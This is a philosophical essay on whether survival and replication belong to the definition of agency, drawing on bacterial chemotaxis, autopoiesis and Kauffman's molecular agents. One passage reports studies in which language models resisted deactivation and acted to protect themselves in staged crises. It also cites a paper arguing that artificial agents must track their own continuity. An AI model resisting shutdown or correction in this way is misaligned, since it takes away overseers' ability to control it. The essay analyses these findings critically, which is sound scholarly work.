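# Whether Survival and Replication Are Necessary to Agency or Are Strategies That Evolution Selects For

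## The question and the distinctions it needs

In a sense broad enough for biology, philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system that behaves as if it wants the world to be a certain way and acts with some competence to make it so. A spider mending its web is an agent in this sense, and so is a person running for a train. Nearly all familiar agents are organisms, and free-living organisms also stay alive for a time and descend from ancestors that lived long enough to reproduce. Some theorists therefore include survival or reproduction in the definition of an agent. Others think an agent needs only a goal and the ability to achieve it. On their view, an agent could reach its goal and stop, but such agents are rare because evolution selects for things that last and copy themselves.

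Studying more organisms will not settle whether agency requires survival and reproduction. Every known cell uses the molecule ATP to carry energy, yet nobody takes ATP to be part of what "alive" means. Cells share it because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Agents might share survival and reproduction for the same reason, or they might share them by definition, as triangles share three sides. The organisms would look the same in either case. The sample is also biased, because it includes an organism only if its parents reproduced. We would therefore find reproducing lineages even if agency had nothing to do with reproduction.

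### What "survival" and "replication" can mean

Survival is the continued existence of the individual agent, not of its family or species. Even with this definition, a requirement that agents "survive" could mean several things.

The claim that survival is necessary to agency could mean that an agent must exist for long enough to act. That is true, but anything that has effects, including an avalanche, must exist for long enough to have them, so nothing about agency follows.

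The claim that survival is necessary to agency could mean that an agent must pursue survival, that is, act so as to go on existing. A hare does this when it bolts from a fox, and it doesn't need to think about death to do so. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) similarly require an agent to change how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of the processes it consists of.

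Or it could mean that an agent has continued existence as a final goal, pursued for its own sake, and not just as an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps with something else. For a parent who looks both ways before crossing the road, survival may be purely instrumental, pursued entirely for the children's sake. The online essay *There is only one goal or drive* takes the extreme position that only self-perpetuation counts and that goals in general are partly an illusion. Evidence that agents protect themselves does not support a claim this strong, since agents that valued survival only instrumentally would behave in much the same way.

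Replication is the production of new individuals that resemble the parent and can themselves reproduce. An individual may replicate, may be able to replicate, or may merely descend from others that did. A healthy wolf that never finds a mate can replicate but does not. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), mentions a "grandchildless" gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura*, which makes all the offspring of a parent with the relevant genotype sterile. The parent has offspring but does not replicate in the full sense, because they cannot reproduce. The offspring could never replicate, though all their ancestors reproduced.

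Whether something belongs to a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants, depends on its history. If belonging to one were necessary for agency, a fly assembled in a laboratory would not be an agent, even if it matched a wild fly molecule for molecule. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, makes the related point that the thesis that organisms really are agents rests on what they do now, so it would hold even if someone had manufactured them.

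### The claims, and what would refute them

The constitutive claim is that pursuing survival is part of what it is to be an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency, belongs on this side because it grounds goals in a system's tendency to keep itself viable. The contingent claim is that pursuing survival is a strategy that some agents have and others could lack.

For replication, the constitutive claim is that an agent must replicate, or at least be able to. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) comes close to this claim by making "self-persistence through replication" the one feature of its minimal agent, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman also makes reproduction a requirement for his molecular agents. The contingent claim is that some agents could exist without even being able to replicate. A theorist can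 hold one constitutive claim and reject the other. Barandiaran and his co-authors, for example, include survival in their definition but not replication.

A constitutive claim covers all agents, so one clear agent without the feature refutes it. But a defender can always answer that the supposed counterexample was never an agent. If the defender's only reason is that the thing fails to preserve itself, no observation could count against the definition. A good counterexample therefore has to qualify as an agent on grounds that both sides already accept. For example, it might follow its target when the target moves and find another route when something blocks its path.

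The contingent claims need a different kind of refutation. An opponent has to argue that a system without the feature could not have goals at all, for instance because nothing could count as success or failure for a thing whose existence was never at stake. Showing that every agent found so far has the feature is not enough, because agents without it may still be possible.

A stopping agent is one that ceases to act, or to exist, once it has reached its goal. People who hold the contingent view usually explain why observers rarely meet stopping agents with the selection argument, which holds that things that last or copy themselves come to outnumber them. This argument could be wrong even if the contingent claims were right, because stopping agents might be possible but rare for another reason, such as being hard to build.

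### Goals that end and goals that do not

Whether an agent can stop depends on the kind of goal it has. Posting a letter is an achievement goal, which is complete once the letter is in the box. Keeping a kitchen clean is a maintenance goal, which is never complete. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) uses this distinction for software agents. The agent drops an achievement goal once it has brought about the desired state. With a maintenance goal, it monitors a condition indefinitely, tries to keep it true, and acts to restore it if it becomes false.

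Continued existence, as a final goal, is a maintenance goal, so an agent that has it never runs out of things to do. But other maintenance goals can also give an agent a lasting reason to look after itself. A machine whose goal is to keep a harbour clear of silt has to stay in working order for as long as the silt keeps coming, unless something else will do the dredging. The letter-writer has a similar reason only until the letter is posted.

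Harland and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that has an experiment to perform and a maintenance goal of keeping enough charge in its battery to return to base. They suggest that when the two conflict, it seems rational to suspend or abort the experiment rather than knowingly let the maintenance goal fail. This ranking is sensible for an expensive rover, but it is the designer's choice. A designer who valued the measurement more than the rover could reverse it, and the rover would drive out on its last charge just as competently.

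### Where self-preservation comes from

If agents are found to protect themselves, there are four places to look for the reason.

- Definition. An observer who reserves the word "agent" for things that preserve themselves will find that all agents do. This explains the observer's results and nothing about the agents.
- Natural selection. Hares that ran from foxes left more descendants than hares that did not, so hares now run.
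- Means-end reasoning. An agent may work out, or behave as if it had worked out, that it cannot reach its goal once something has destroyed it.
- Design or training. Engineers gave the rover its battery rule.

The last three are causes, and we should expect different behavior from each. Selection can leave an animal protecting itself even when this serves none of its current aims. Means-end reasoning should produce self-protection only while the agent is still needed to achieve the goal. Design can produce either pattern, or no self-protection at all.

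The four are hard to keep apart in practice. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, explains AI agents' resistance to deactivation in means-end terms. A goal-driven system benefits from staying functional, so the explanation does not require a survival instinct. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, turns a similar idea into a requirement. It argues that an artificial system capable of "basic action" must keep track of its own continuity, because it needs to keep running to fulfil its long-term goals. But this reason does not apply to an agent with a brief goal, or to one whose goal will come about without its further help, so the means-end argument cannot by itself support a definition of all agents.

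Experiments have not separated the causes either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation in language models, one of which put 16 models into staged crises. The models acted to protect themselves, but the scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve their goals. The review concludes that the evidence cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to an end from simpler patterns of behaviour triggered by the scenario.

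### When natural selection operates

Since the selection argument leans on natural selection, it matters what selection needs. Lewontin gave the summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
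3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The list does not include scarcity. Selection can occur between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that one divides faster. The list does not include goals either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a mixture with a copying enzyme and let copying errors accumulate. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that started in equal numbers would outnumber ordinary RNA by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. Few people would call a strand of RNA in a test tube an agent, so replicating under selection does not look sufficient for agency, whether or not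 it is necessary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that natural selection requires the variation to cause the difference in reproduction. If lightning happens to kill the fastest hares, the next generation may be slower, but not because of selection for slowness. Lewontin's later version of the conditions, from 1985 and quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, mentions only numbers of offspring, immediate or remote. On that wording, an individual's survival counts only to the extent that it affects how many descendants the individual has.

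### Several uses of one word

Part of the disagreement about agency is about the word. As Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* reports, biologists have no agreed definition of it, and some reject it for any organism except humans. Okasha separates four concepts that are already in use:

- The minimal concept is that of doing something, as opposed to having something happen to one. A rat that moves its paw to a lever is an agent in this sense, and a rat whose paw a scientist moves is not. Hearts and mitochondria qualify. Species do not, since extinction is something that happens to them.
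- In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. Thermostats count, and so do virtually all organisms.
- In economics, a rational agent chooses consistently enough to behave as if it were maximising some quantity.
- In philosophy, an intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. A bacterium does not.

None of the four mentions survival or replication. Okasha objects that none of them captures what distinguishes whole organisms from their own cells and organs, many of which also show flexible, goal-directed behaviour. He suggests that the missing element is autonomy, and definitions based on survival include something like it. A biologist who wants "agent" to mark what is special about organisms therefore has a good reason to include self-maintenance (a system's continual rebuilding of the parts and conditions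 it depends on) in the definition, but an economist modelling a bidder at an auction does not.

Published definitions of agency divide the same way. Quanta Magazine quotes one by the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh. Barandiaran and his co-authors list many from robotics and computer science, including those of Pattie Maes and of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) and Adlam, McQueen and Waegell's *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) each give another.

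| Definition from | What makes something an agent | Includes |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | It regulates its dealings with its environment by norms that its own viability sets | Survival |
| Sultan, Moczek and Walsh | It contributes to its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself | Survival |
| *A Matter of Time* | It keeps itself viable and adjusts its dealings with the world in light of what has not yet happened | Survival |
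| *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* | It is a self that persists by replicating | Replication |
| Russell and Norvig | An observer can view it as sensing its environment and acting on it | Neither |
| Maes | It tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment | Neither |
| Templeton Foundation | It can make goal-directed changes to itself and its environment | Neither |
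| Adlam and colleagues | It models the world, compares the likely results of its possible actions and reliably takes the best | Neither |

A dispute about agency is verbal when the parties agree about what a system does, how it came to do it and what it would do in other circumstances, and disagree only about whether to call it an agent. Much of the argument over thermostats and mitochondria is verbal. Adlam and her co-authors say that they do not claim there is a single correct notion of agency, and that different fields may need different ones.

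These grounds do not justify dismissing the whole subject, because different models of the same system can lead to predictions that an experiment can tell apart. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives the example of a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist who models it as a set of feedback loops expects no learning from one trial to the next. A developmental biologist who models it as a collection of competent parts expects it to cope with disturbances that simple feedback could not handle.

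The constitutive claim about survival also has a version that we can't settle by choosing a definition of "agent". Its defenders can accept the broad definition, a system that behaves as if it wants something and acts competently to get it, and still hold that only a system that has to keep itself going could have a goal of its own. On this view, everything else has only the goals that somebody else reads into it.

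## A bacterium swimming towards food: the case for making survival part of agency

Those who argue that survival is part of agency often begin with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which finds its way to sugar without a brain, eyes or any means of steering. It is a good test case because biologists know which molecules produce this behaviour, so they can ask exactly what the cell responds to.

### How *E. coli* climbs a sugar gradient

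*E. coli* swims with flagella, long filaments turned by rotary motors at the cell's surface. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the cell "runs", swimming in a fairly straight line. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a largely random direction. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces a track from 1972 in which one cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of about 21 micrometres a second.

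The cell cannot aim a run, but it can change how soon the run ends. While the sugar concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer on average than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the source by a crooked route. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

To do this, the cell has to register that the concentration is rising. It compares the present with the recent past, as Macnab and Koshland concluded in 1972 from strobe images of swimming bacteria. Hazelbauer (2012), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, gives the mechanism. For the sugar galactose it works like this:

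1. Galactose binds to a protein between the cell's two membranes, and the pair then binds to a receptor.
2. The receptor slows down an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a messenger protein.
3. The messenger makes the motors turn clockwise only when it carries phosphate. With less of it about, the cell tumbles less and the run continues.
4. Other enzymes gradually adjust the receptor until everything returns to its usual level, even though the galactose is still there.

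The adjustment lags behind the binding by about four seconds. A change in concentration therefore affects how often the cell tumbles, but a steady concentration has no lasting effect. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the cell has no access to its own position. It detects a sugar gradient only as a concentration that rises and falls as it swims.

### Why sugar might matter to a bacterium

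So far, this description could also fit a small machine. The case that a bacterium is more than that starts with autopoiesis ("self-production"), a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s for what they thought distinguished living things. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains it with a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins work only after they have folded into the right shape, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what goes in and out, and it is made of the cell's own proteins and fats. Removing any part of this loop soon stops the rest.

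The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that an organism has a goal simply because of how it exists. Unlike a stone, it has to keep exchanging material with its surroundings and rebuilding itself in order to last. He wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal," in a passage that Barandiaran and colleagues quote.

Varela, Andreas Weber and Evan Thompson applied this idea to the bacterium's food. Sucrose is food because a metabolism needs it, not because of anything in its molecular structure. Acid dissolves limestone and kills bacteria, but it seems natural to call it bad only for the bacteria. On their view, things are good or bad only for a system that can die. They use the term "sense-making" for the process by which an organism picks out what is good or bad for it.

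A cell that merely keeps producing itself is either intact or not, and autopoiesis doesn't require it to do anything when conditions get worse. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who helped write the definition of agency discussed below, therefore added adaptivity. *Strange (mental) machines*, by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, quotes a version in which an adaptive system responds when its state is heading towards the limit of what it can survive, and changes how it interacts with its environment in a way that tends to keep it from crossing that limit. A bacterium that swims off when its sugar is running low, well before it starves, is adaptive in this sense.

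The remaining idea is precariousness. Each process in a living cell would run down on its own and continues only because the others support it. A precarious system's existence is therefore never secure, and it has to keep working to maintain itself. In the terms of the previous section, it has a maintenance goal from the moment it exists.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turned this tradition into a definition. They began with three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

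- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, so that nobody else has to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what it does, at least some of the time.
- Normativity: the system regulates what it does according to norms (they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably) that it generates itself.

They tried the conditions on five cases:

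| Case | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in or losing water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

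The verdicts apply to particular interactions. The person with tremors is an agent when she picks up a cup, and so is the kitten when it crawls to its mother.

The condition of asymmetry is harder to state than it looks. It can't simply mean that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor does a statistical measure of influence help much with a diver, whose fall is physically almost the same as that of someone who slips off the cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, they write:

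dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

In the first two equations, agent and environment each change in a way that depends on both. Q stands for the conditions under which they interact, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. The third equation breaks this symmetry by having the agent's own state change one of those conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver's leg muscles do this when she jumps, and the jump is still her action even though gravity then takes over.

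Their full definition then replaces the three conditions with a description of a system that would meet them. A system is an agent, for a particular interaction with its environment, if:

1. it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down in isolation, and the network as a whole needs certain conditions that depend on the environment; and
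2. it modulates the interaction in a way that helps maintain some of the processes it consists of.

Lecuit also reproduces a 1967 paper by John Armstrong, Julius Adler and Margaret Dahl, who isolated 40 mutants of *E. coli* that swim but do not gather round food. The one they studied most closely grew and used up its food at normal rates in the laboratory. It was as alive as any other *E. coli* and rebuilt itself just as well, but it swam randomly. Under this definition, which applies "for a particular interaction", the mutant is not an agent when it swims. A system that maintains itself is therefore an agent only if its behaviour contributes to that maintenance.

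Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio offer a closely related view, usually known as the organizational account. It is based on constraints, which channel a process in one direction rather than another, as an enzyme does with a chemical reaction. In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one of the others for its existence and helps produce at least one of them, a property called organizational closure. Jaeger uses the account to distinguish organisms from candle flames and hurricanes, which also keep going by consuming energy but do not build a network of constraints that produce one another. For Moreno and Mossio, agency is the part of closure that manages the organism's interactions with its surroundings. They present this as a theory of living things, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues deliberately leave room for agents whose processes are not metabolic.

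### The argument step by step

Both accounts rely on roughly the following argument.

1. An agent acts by a norm, a standard on which what it does can succeed or fail.
2. The norm must be the agent's own. It is not enough that an observer or a designer has a standard in mind.
3. A self-producing, precarious system falls apart unless it keeps certain conditions within limits.
4. These limits follow from the system's own organisation. So the system has norms of its own.
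5. Nothing else could give a system norms of its own.
6. So every agent's norms are, at bottom, norms of staying in existence.
7. To act by such norms is to act so as to stay in existence. So every agent pursues survival.

The step from "has its own norms" to "has survival as its norm" depends on premise 5. The earlier premises could be true of bacteria even if some other agent got its norms from a different source, such as learning. Without premise 5, the argument shows only that self-maintenance is one way to have a goal of one's own, which is compatible with the contingent claim.

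What supports premise 5? Barandiaran and colleagues give an argument about individuality that a defender could adapt. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer draws a line round it, then something must make the observer an individual, and if that is a further observer, the explanation never ends. The same goes for norms. If every goal came from somebody else's goal, there would be no first goal. This is a good reason to think that some systems have goals they did not get from anyone. It does not show that all such goals are about survival, or that a goal stops being a system's own because it had an outside source. (Whether a machine's goals are merely borrowed from its builders is a question for the homing torpedo.)

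Premise 4 also has critics, some from within the same tradition. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe a school, the Autopoietic Theory of Cognition, whose members hold that a cell only seems to be directed towards something. In their view, we see goals in bacteria for much the same reason that people once saw the sun going round the earth. Counting it as a failure when a cell runs out of sugar and falls apart already assumes that the cell is supposed to stay together.

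Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues raise another problem about sense-making. If a bacterium evaluates its situation, some process in it must do the evaluating. If that process is blind chemistry, it is unclear what the word "evaluate" adds. If the process must itself evaluate, the regress starts again.

These objections are serious for anyone who claims that bacteria have goals in a rich sense. They matter less if we use "agent" in the broad working sense. But a defender of premise 5 needs the rich sense, because in the working sense a guided machine can have goals too.

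Laboratory experiments can test the last step of the argument by checking whether the bacterium acts so as to stay in existence or does something else that usually has this result.

### Adler's experiments

In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria sense the energy they get from their food. If so, a bacterium would steer by what benefits it, which would fit the survival view well. Adler, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, tested the idea in a 1969 paper that Lecuit reproduces in part.

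He pushed a thin glass tube containing a dissolved chemical into a drop of liquid full of *E. coli*. The chemical diffused out and formed a gradient. After an hour he took out the tube, washed the outside, spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. Around 3,000 bacteria wandered into a tube with no attractant, and he subtracted these from the count.

Some excellent foods did not attract the bacteria. *E. coli* grew about as well on gluconate as on glucose, doubling every 1.1 and 1.2 hours respectively. Yet at the best concentration, glucose brought 187,000 bacteria into the tube, while gluconate produced no measurable response. The bacteria also ignored glycerol and pyruvate, both of which they can live on. The cell turns the amino acid serine, a strong attractant, into pyruvate, so if the bacteria were responding to what they got out of serine,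 pyruvate should have attracted them too. Adler checked that foods like pyruvate were not disabling the bacteria. When he combined them with an attractant, the cells responded to it as usual.

Adler also tried the reverse, offering the bacteria chemicals they could not use. One mutant strain had defects in all three genes for the enzymes needed to metabolise galactose, and another lacked those genes altogether. Both swam strongly towards galactose, which he had purified to rule out traces of glucose as the explanation. Normal bacteria also swam towards chemicals that were related to their usual attractants but that they could barely metabolise.

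Adler concluded that bacteria detect the attractants themselves, using dedicated receptors. Hazelbauer, who joined Adler's laboratory as a student in 1968, describes the response as "independent of benefit".

This is a problem for the definition. The mutant has the same receptors and motors as a normal bacterium and follows the galactose gradient just as well. But this does nothing to maintain the mutant, so by the second clause of the definition, only the normal bacterium is an agent when it swims towards galactose.

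A defender can plausibly say that the mutant is an agent making a mistake, since having a norm implies that one can fail to meet it. But the definition requires the behaviour to contribute to maintenance, and the mutant's never does. The defender would have to say that swimming towards galactose normally helps. "Normally" must then refer to other bacteria, presumably the mutant's ancestors, which could digest what they found. But then the norm would come from the history of the lineage, when the aim was to find it in the present organisation of the individual.

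### Bacteria that steer by their metabolism

Barandiaran and Di Paolo, who co-wrote the 2009 definition, responded to this challenge the following year. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), they and Egbert argue that biologists generalised too quickly from Adler's results. The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, for example, is not attracted to chemicals it cannot metabolise, even when they closely resemble chemicals that attract it. If an experimenter blocks the metabolism of one attractant, the cells are no longer attracted to it but still respond to the others. Even in *E. coli*, later researchers observed attraction to glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler had used.

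Egbert and colleagues then built a computer model to find out how little machinery such behaviour needs. Each simulated cell takes in a source of energy and a source of material and combines them into a catalyst. The catalyst speeds up its own production but also decays, so the cell's "metabolism" dies down if supplies run out. The cell has no receptors, and its probability of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A well-fed cell tumbles so much that it stays where it is, while one short of supplies tumbles less and moves away.

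The model cells gathered round food. When the experimenters spread an alternative food evenly everywhere, the cells stopped gathering because they were already well fed where they were. They also moved away from a poison that interfered with their metabolism, although nothing in them detected the poison itself. In another run, the experimenters placed two foods in separate corners and, halfway through, added a chemical that made one of them impossible to metabolise. The cells abandoned that food's corner and stayed in the other.

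This last result is almost the opposite of Adler's. His mutants kept swimming towards a sugar that was useless to them, while the model cells left a sugar as soon as it became useless. The model describes a second way of finding food, in which the cell does respond to its own condition, so it doesn't explain away the galactose mutants. The glycerol evidence doesn't explain them either, because it concerns a food that Adler thought the bacteria ignored. Egbert and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* may have both mechanisms, and they offer the model as a proof of concept.

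Having both mechanisms would make sense. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) describes a later model in which simple versions of each fail to keep the cell alive in certain situations, and a simple switch between them can be enough to combine the two.

Metabolism-based chemotaxis is the best biological evidence for the survival view, which is why the table above uses a bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. But Egbert and colleagues weaken the case in their 2010 paper by saying that the catalyst did not strictly need to speed up its own production for the cells to find food, and that a simpler reaction could have captured much of the behaviour. They included self-production because they wanted to model a metabolism. So the steering works in much the same way in a system that does not produce itself.

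A footnote in the 2009 paper raises a further difficulty. Barandiaran and colleagues write that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the agent is in, acts as an external constraint on the agent. The receptor pathway that Adler discovered looks a lot like such a subsystem. Taken strictly, the footnote would mean that the best-understood behaviour of the best-understood bacterium is not something the bacterium does. Most biologists would reject the definition rather than accept that conclusion.

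### Existing and trying to exist

A more modest thesis is that agency requires thinghood, meaning that an agent has to be a thing and that to be a thing is to persist. To judge whether a system acts coherently, an observer has to recognise it as the same system from one moment to the next. Natural selection also requires persisting things, since without them there is nothing to select.

The free energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, offers one account of what makes something a thing. On this account, a thing has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that prevents its inside and outside from influencing each other directly. In a cell, for example, the states inside and outside affect each other only through the membrane. The thing exists only as long as this separation holds.

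Some such requirement is surely right, but it doesn't imply that agents pursue survival, and neither does the requirement that an agent exist for long enough to act. Existence is a precondition of acting, and a precondition can hold without the agent doing anything about it. A runner, for example, needs friction between her shoes and the road, but she doesn't run in order to maintain that friction.

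Thinghood is also required only for as long as the task lasts. If a task takes ten seconds, the agent has to be the same recognisable thing for those ten seconds, but not afterwards. A stopping agent that falls apart the moment it succeeds fully meets the requirement.

A supporter of the free energy principle may reply that the principle goes further, because one can describe anything that persists as if it acted to stay within its usual range of states. But a description that fits everything that persists also fits things that do nothing to protect themselves, so it can't distinguish a hare from a pebble.

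### Agency without metabolism

Since 2009 some members of the tradition have loosened the connection between agency and life. The original definition already allowed for this, because its interdependent processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, social habits or sensorimotor loops, in which movement changes what an animal senses, which prompts further movement. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) treats agency as organised autonomy from the protocell to the human being, and recognises a sensorimotor autonomy alongside the basic kind.

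Smoking after dinner makes a person more likely to do it again tomorrow, and habits fade without use. Habits that support one another might then form a network that keeps itself going, with its own standards of success. But such a network need not be good for the body it runs on. A smoker who walks two miles in the rain to buy cigarettes is acting competently by a norm of her own, even though that norm works against her survival. Under sensorimotor autonomy, agency still involves something that maintains itself, but that need not be the living individual.

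*I Act Therefore I Live?* draws a similar conclusion about groups of people and about humans working with machines. It argues that both can meet the three conditions, although neither is alive in the biological sense. They meet them only because they have living members, but an artificial system might one day do so without any, and it would then function just like an organism without being alive.

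Jaeger disagrees. He holds that agency, in the sense that applies to organisms, belongs only to living matter, and that nobody should call an algorithm an agent. An organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm gets its goals, data and whole computing environment from people. He grants that programs can imitate self-production, as researchers have known since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. But he thinks a simulation of an organism must leave something out. In a cell, the molecules that read the genetic instructions are products of those instructions, while engineers design computers to keep software and hardware as separate as possible. More computing power would not help, in his view, because agency depends on how a system is organised and not on its size.

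The differences he describes between cells and computers are real. Whether they are differences in agency again depends on premise 5, because he assumes that a system without a drive to preserve itself has no goals of its own. His standard is also difficult for bacteria to meet. He says that organisms are agents because they define and pursue their own goals, but bacteria did not choose galactose as a goal. Natural selection gave them a receptor for it, and Adler's mutants still swim towards galactose even though they gain nothing from it.

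Jaeger admits exceptions to the rule that organisms aim to stay alive. In a footnote he says that most cases of self-sacrifice make sense once we consider the benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species. This may well explain why such behaviour exists, but the explanation depends on what happens to other individuals, so we can't use it in a definition of agency that rests on the agent's own survival.

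## Kauffman's molecular agent and the mule: the case for making replication part of agency

An animal that dies for its young is hard to reconcile with definitions of agency based on survival, but it fits a definition based on replication, which requires an agent to produce young. Stuart Kauffman proposed such a definition, though he was thinking about bacteria, not self-sacrifice.

Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, starts with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. We naturally say that it is going to get food, but a bacterium is a physical system, and physics describes only what happens, not what anyone does. Kauffman therefore asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. He tentatively answers that it must be able to reproduce itself and to perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle, and he calls such a system an autonomous agent.

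### What a work cycle is

An engine completes a work cycle when it has done some work and is back in the state it started from, ready to go again. Kauffman's example is the idealised engine of the French engineer Sadi Carnot, a cylinder of gas that can slide between a hot block and a cold one:

1. The gas starts hot and compressed. With the cylinder against the hot block, the gas expands and pushes the piston out.
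2. The cylinder moves away from both blocks. The gas keeps expanding and cools.
3. With the cylinder against the cold block, someone pushes the piston back in. The block draws off heat, which helps because a gas that stays cool takes less work to compress.
4. Away from both blocks again, further compression heats the gas to its original temperature.

The gas expands by itself, but somebody or something has to compress it. Expansion yields more work than compression requires. In a real engine, gears and rods make each step happen at the right time.

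In *Autonomous Agents*, a chapter of his book *Investigations*, Kauffman (2000) contrasts this with a cannonball that knocks over a steel beam, which hits a lever, which tosses a ball in the air. That contraption also does work, but only once, unless somebody reloads the cannon and stands the beam up again.

A steam engine performs work cycles but does not reproduce, so it fails Kauffman's definition. Some molecules also fail because they copy themselves without performing work cycles. The chemist Reza Ghadiri made a chain of 32 amino acids that joins two fragments, of 15 and 17, into a copy of itself, but the reaction runs towards equilibrium and nothing resets it. A bacterium meets the definition because it divides and its flagella go through work cycles as it swims.

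### The chemical agent, reaction by reaction

To show that something much simpler than a cell could meet the definition, Kauffman designed a hypothetical chemical system with three linked reactions.

- Copying: a DNA strand six letters long helps two three-letter pieces join up. The result is another six-letter strand, which can do the same. Left alone, the reaction reaches an equilibrium in which strands break apart as fast as they form. Günter von Kiedrowski achieved this much in the laboratory in 1986.
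- Driving: pyrophosphate, which consists of two phosphates joined together, releases energy when it splits. Kauffman couples the split to the copying, and the energy pushes the number of six-letter strands above its equilibrium level.
- Recharging: an electron absorbs light, and when it drops back to its normal state the energy joins the phosphates up again. One of the three-letter pieces serves as the catalyst.

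Two feedbacks serve as the gears. Single phosphates make the six-letter strand a better catalyst, so copying speeds up once it is under way. Pyrophosphate inhibits its own production, so recharging starts only when the supply has run down. Phosphate therefore circulates between its single and joined forms, and this circulation is the work cycle. The light and the three-letter pieces are the system's food. If all the reactions ran backwards, the system would break its DNA into pieces and give off light, so Kauffman compares it to a flashlight.

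He and four colleagues simulated the system with equations containing 13 adjustable constants. They fed in DNA pieces and light at a steady rate and removed the finished strands. The full system turned the available energy into new strands more efficiently than the copying reaction alone. They could improve its efficiency further by making small random changes to the constants and selecting the more efficient versions. Kauffman concluded that natural selection would favour agents over molecules that merely copy themselves. But the model assumes that the ingredients stay together. He acknowledges that the reactions would be very slow in a dilute solution, and that a complete agent would have to build its own container and divide it among its offspring.

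In this design, reproduction is the purpose of the engine's work. If we changed the chemistry so that the energy went into making some unrelated molecule, the phosphate would still circulate, but it would be hard to say that the system was doing anything on its own behalf.

The system would also benefit from its own work if it used the energy to repair damaged strands instead of making new ones. Kauffman mentions that the system could later use the energy stored in the extra strands to correct errors, as cells do. His example is therefore a good argument that an agent's work should benefit it in some way, but self-maintenance would meet that requirement as well as replication does.

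The chemical system is also a poor agent in the broad working sense. It does not look for light or move away from anything harmful. Kauffman and a co-author later expanded the definition into five conditions, which they consider necessary for the simplest biological agents and believe to be jointly sufficient:

1. The system reproduces by autocatalysis, which means that its products help to make more of themselves.
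2. It performs work cycles.
3. The individuals that reproduce have boundaries.
4. Its work builds constraints, such as membranes, which channel energy into further work.
5. It has evolved to choose and act in response to food or poison.

The last condition adds the behaviour that first made the bacterium look like an agent. It also requires a history of evolution, which the original definition did not.

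### How firmly Kauffman holds the definition

Kauffman says in *Autonomous Agents* that he struggled for weeks to find his definition and does not know how to derive it from anything more basic. In *What must a physical system be to be able to act on its own behalf?* (2002), he says that he isn't sure of his answer and wonders whether there is a better one. In his talk *The Adjacent Possible* (2003), he says that the definition is true of all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases", though he doesn't say which.

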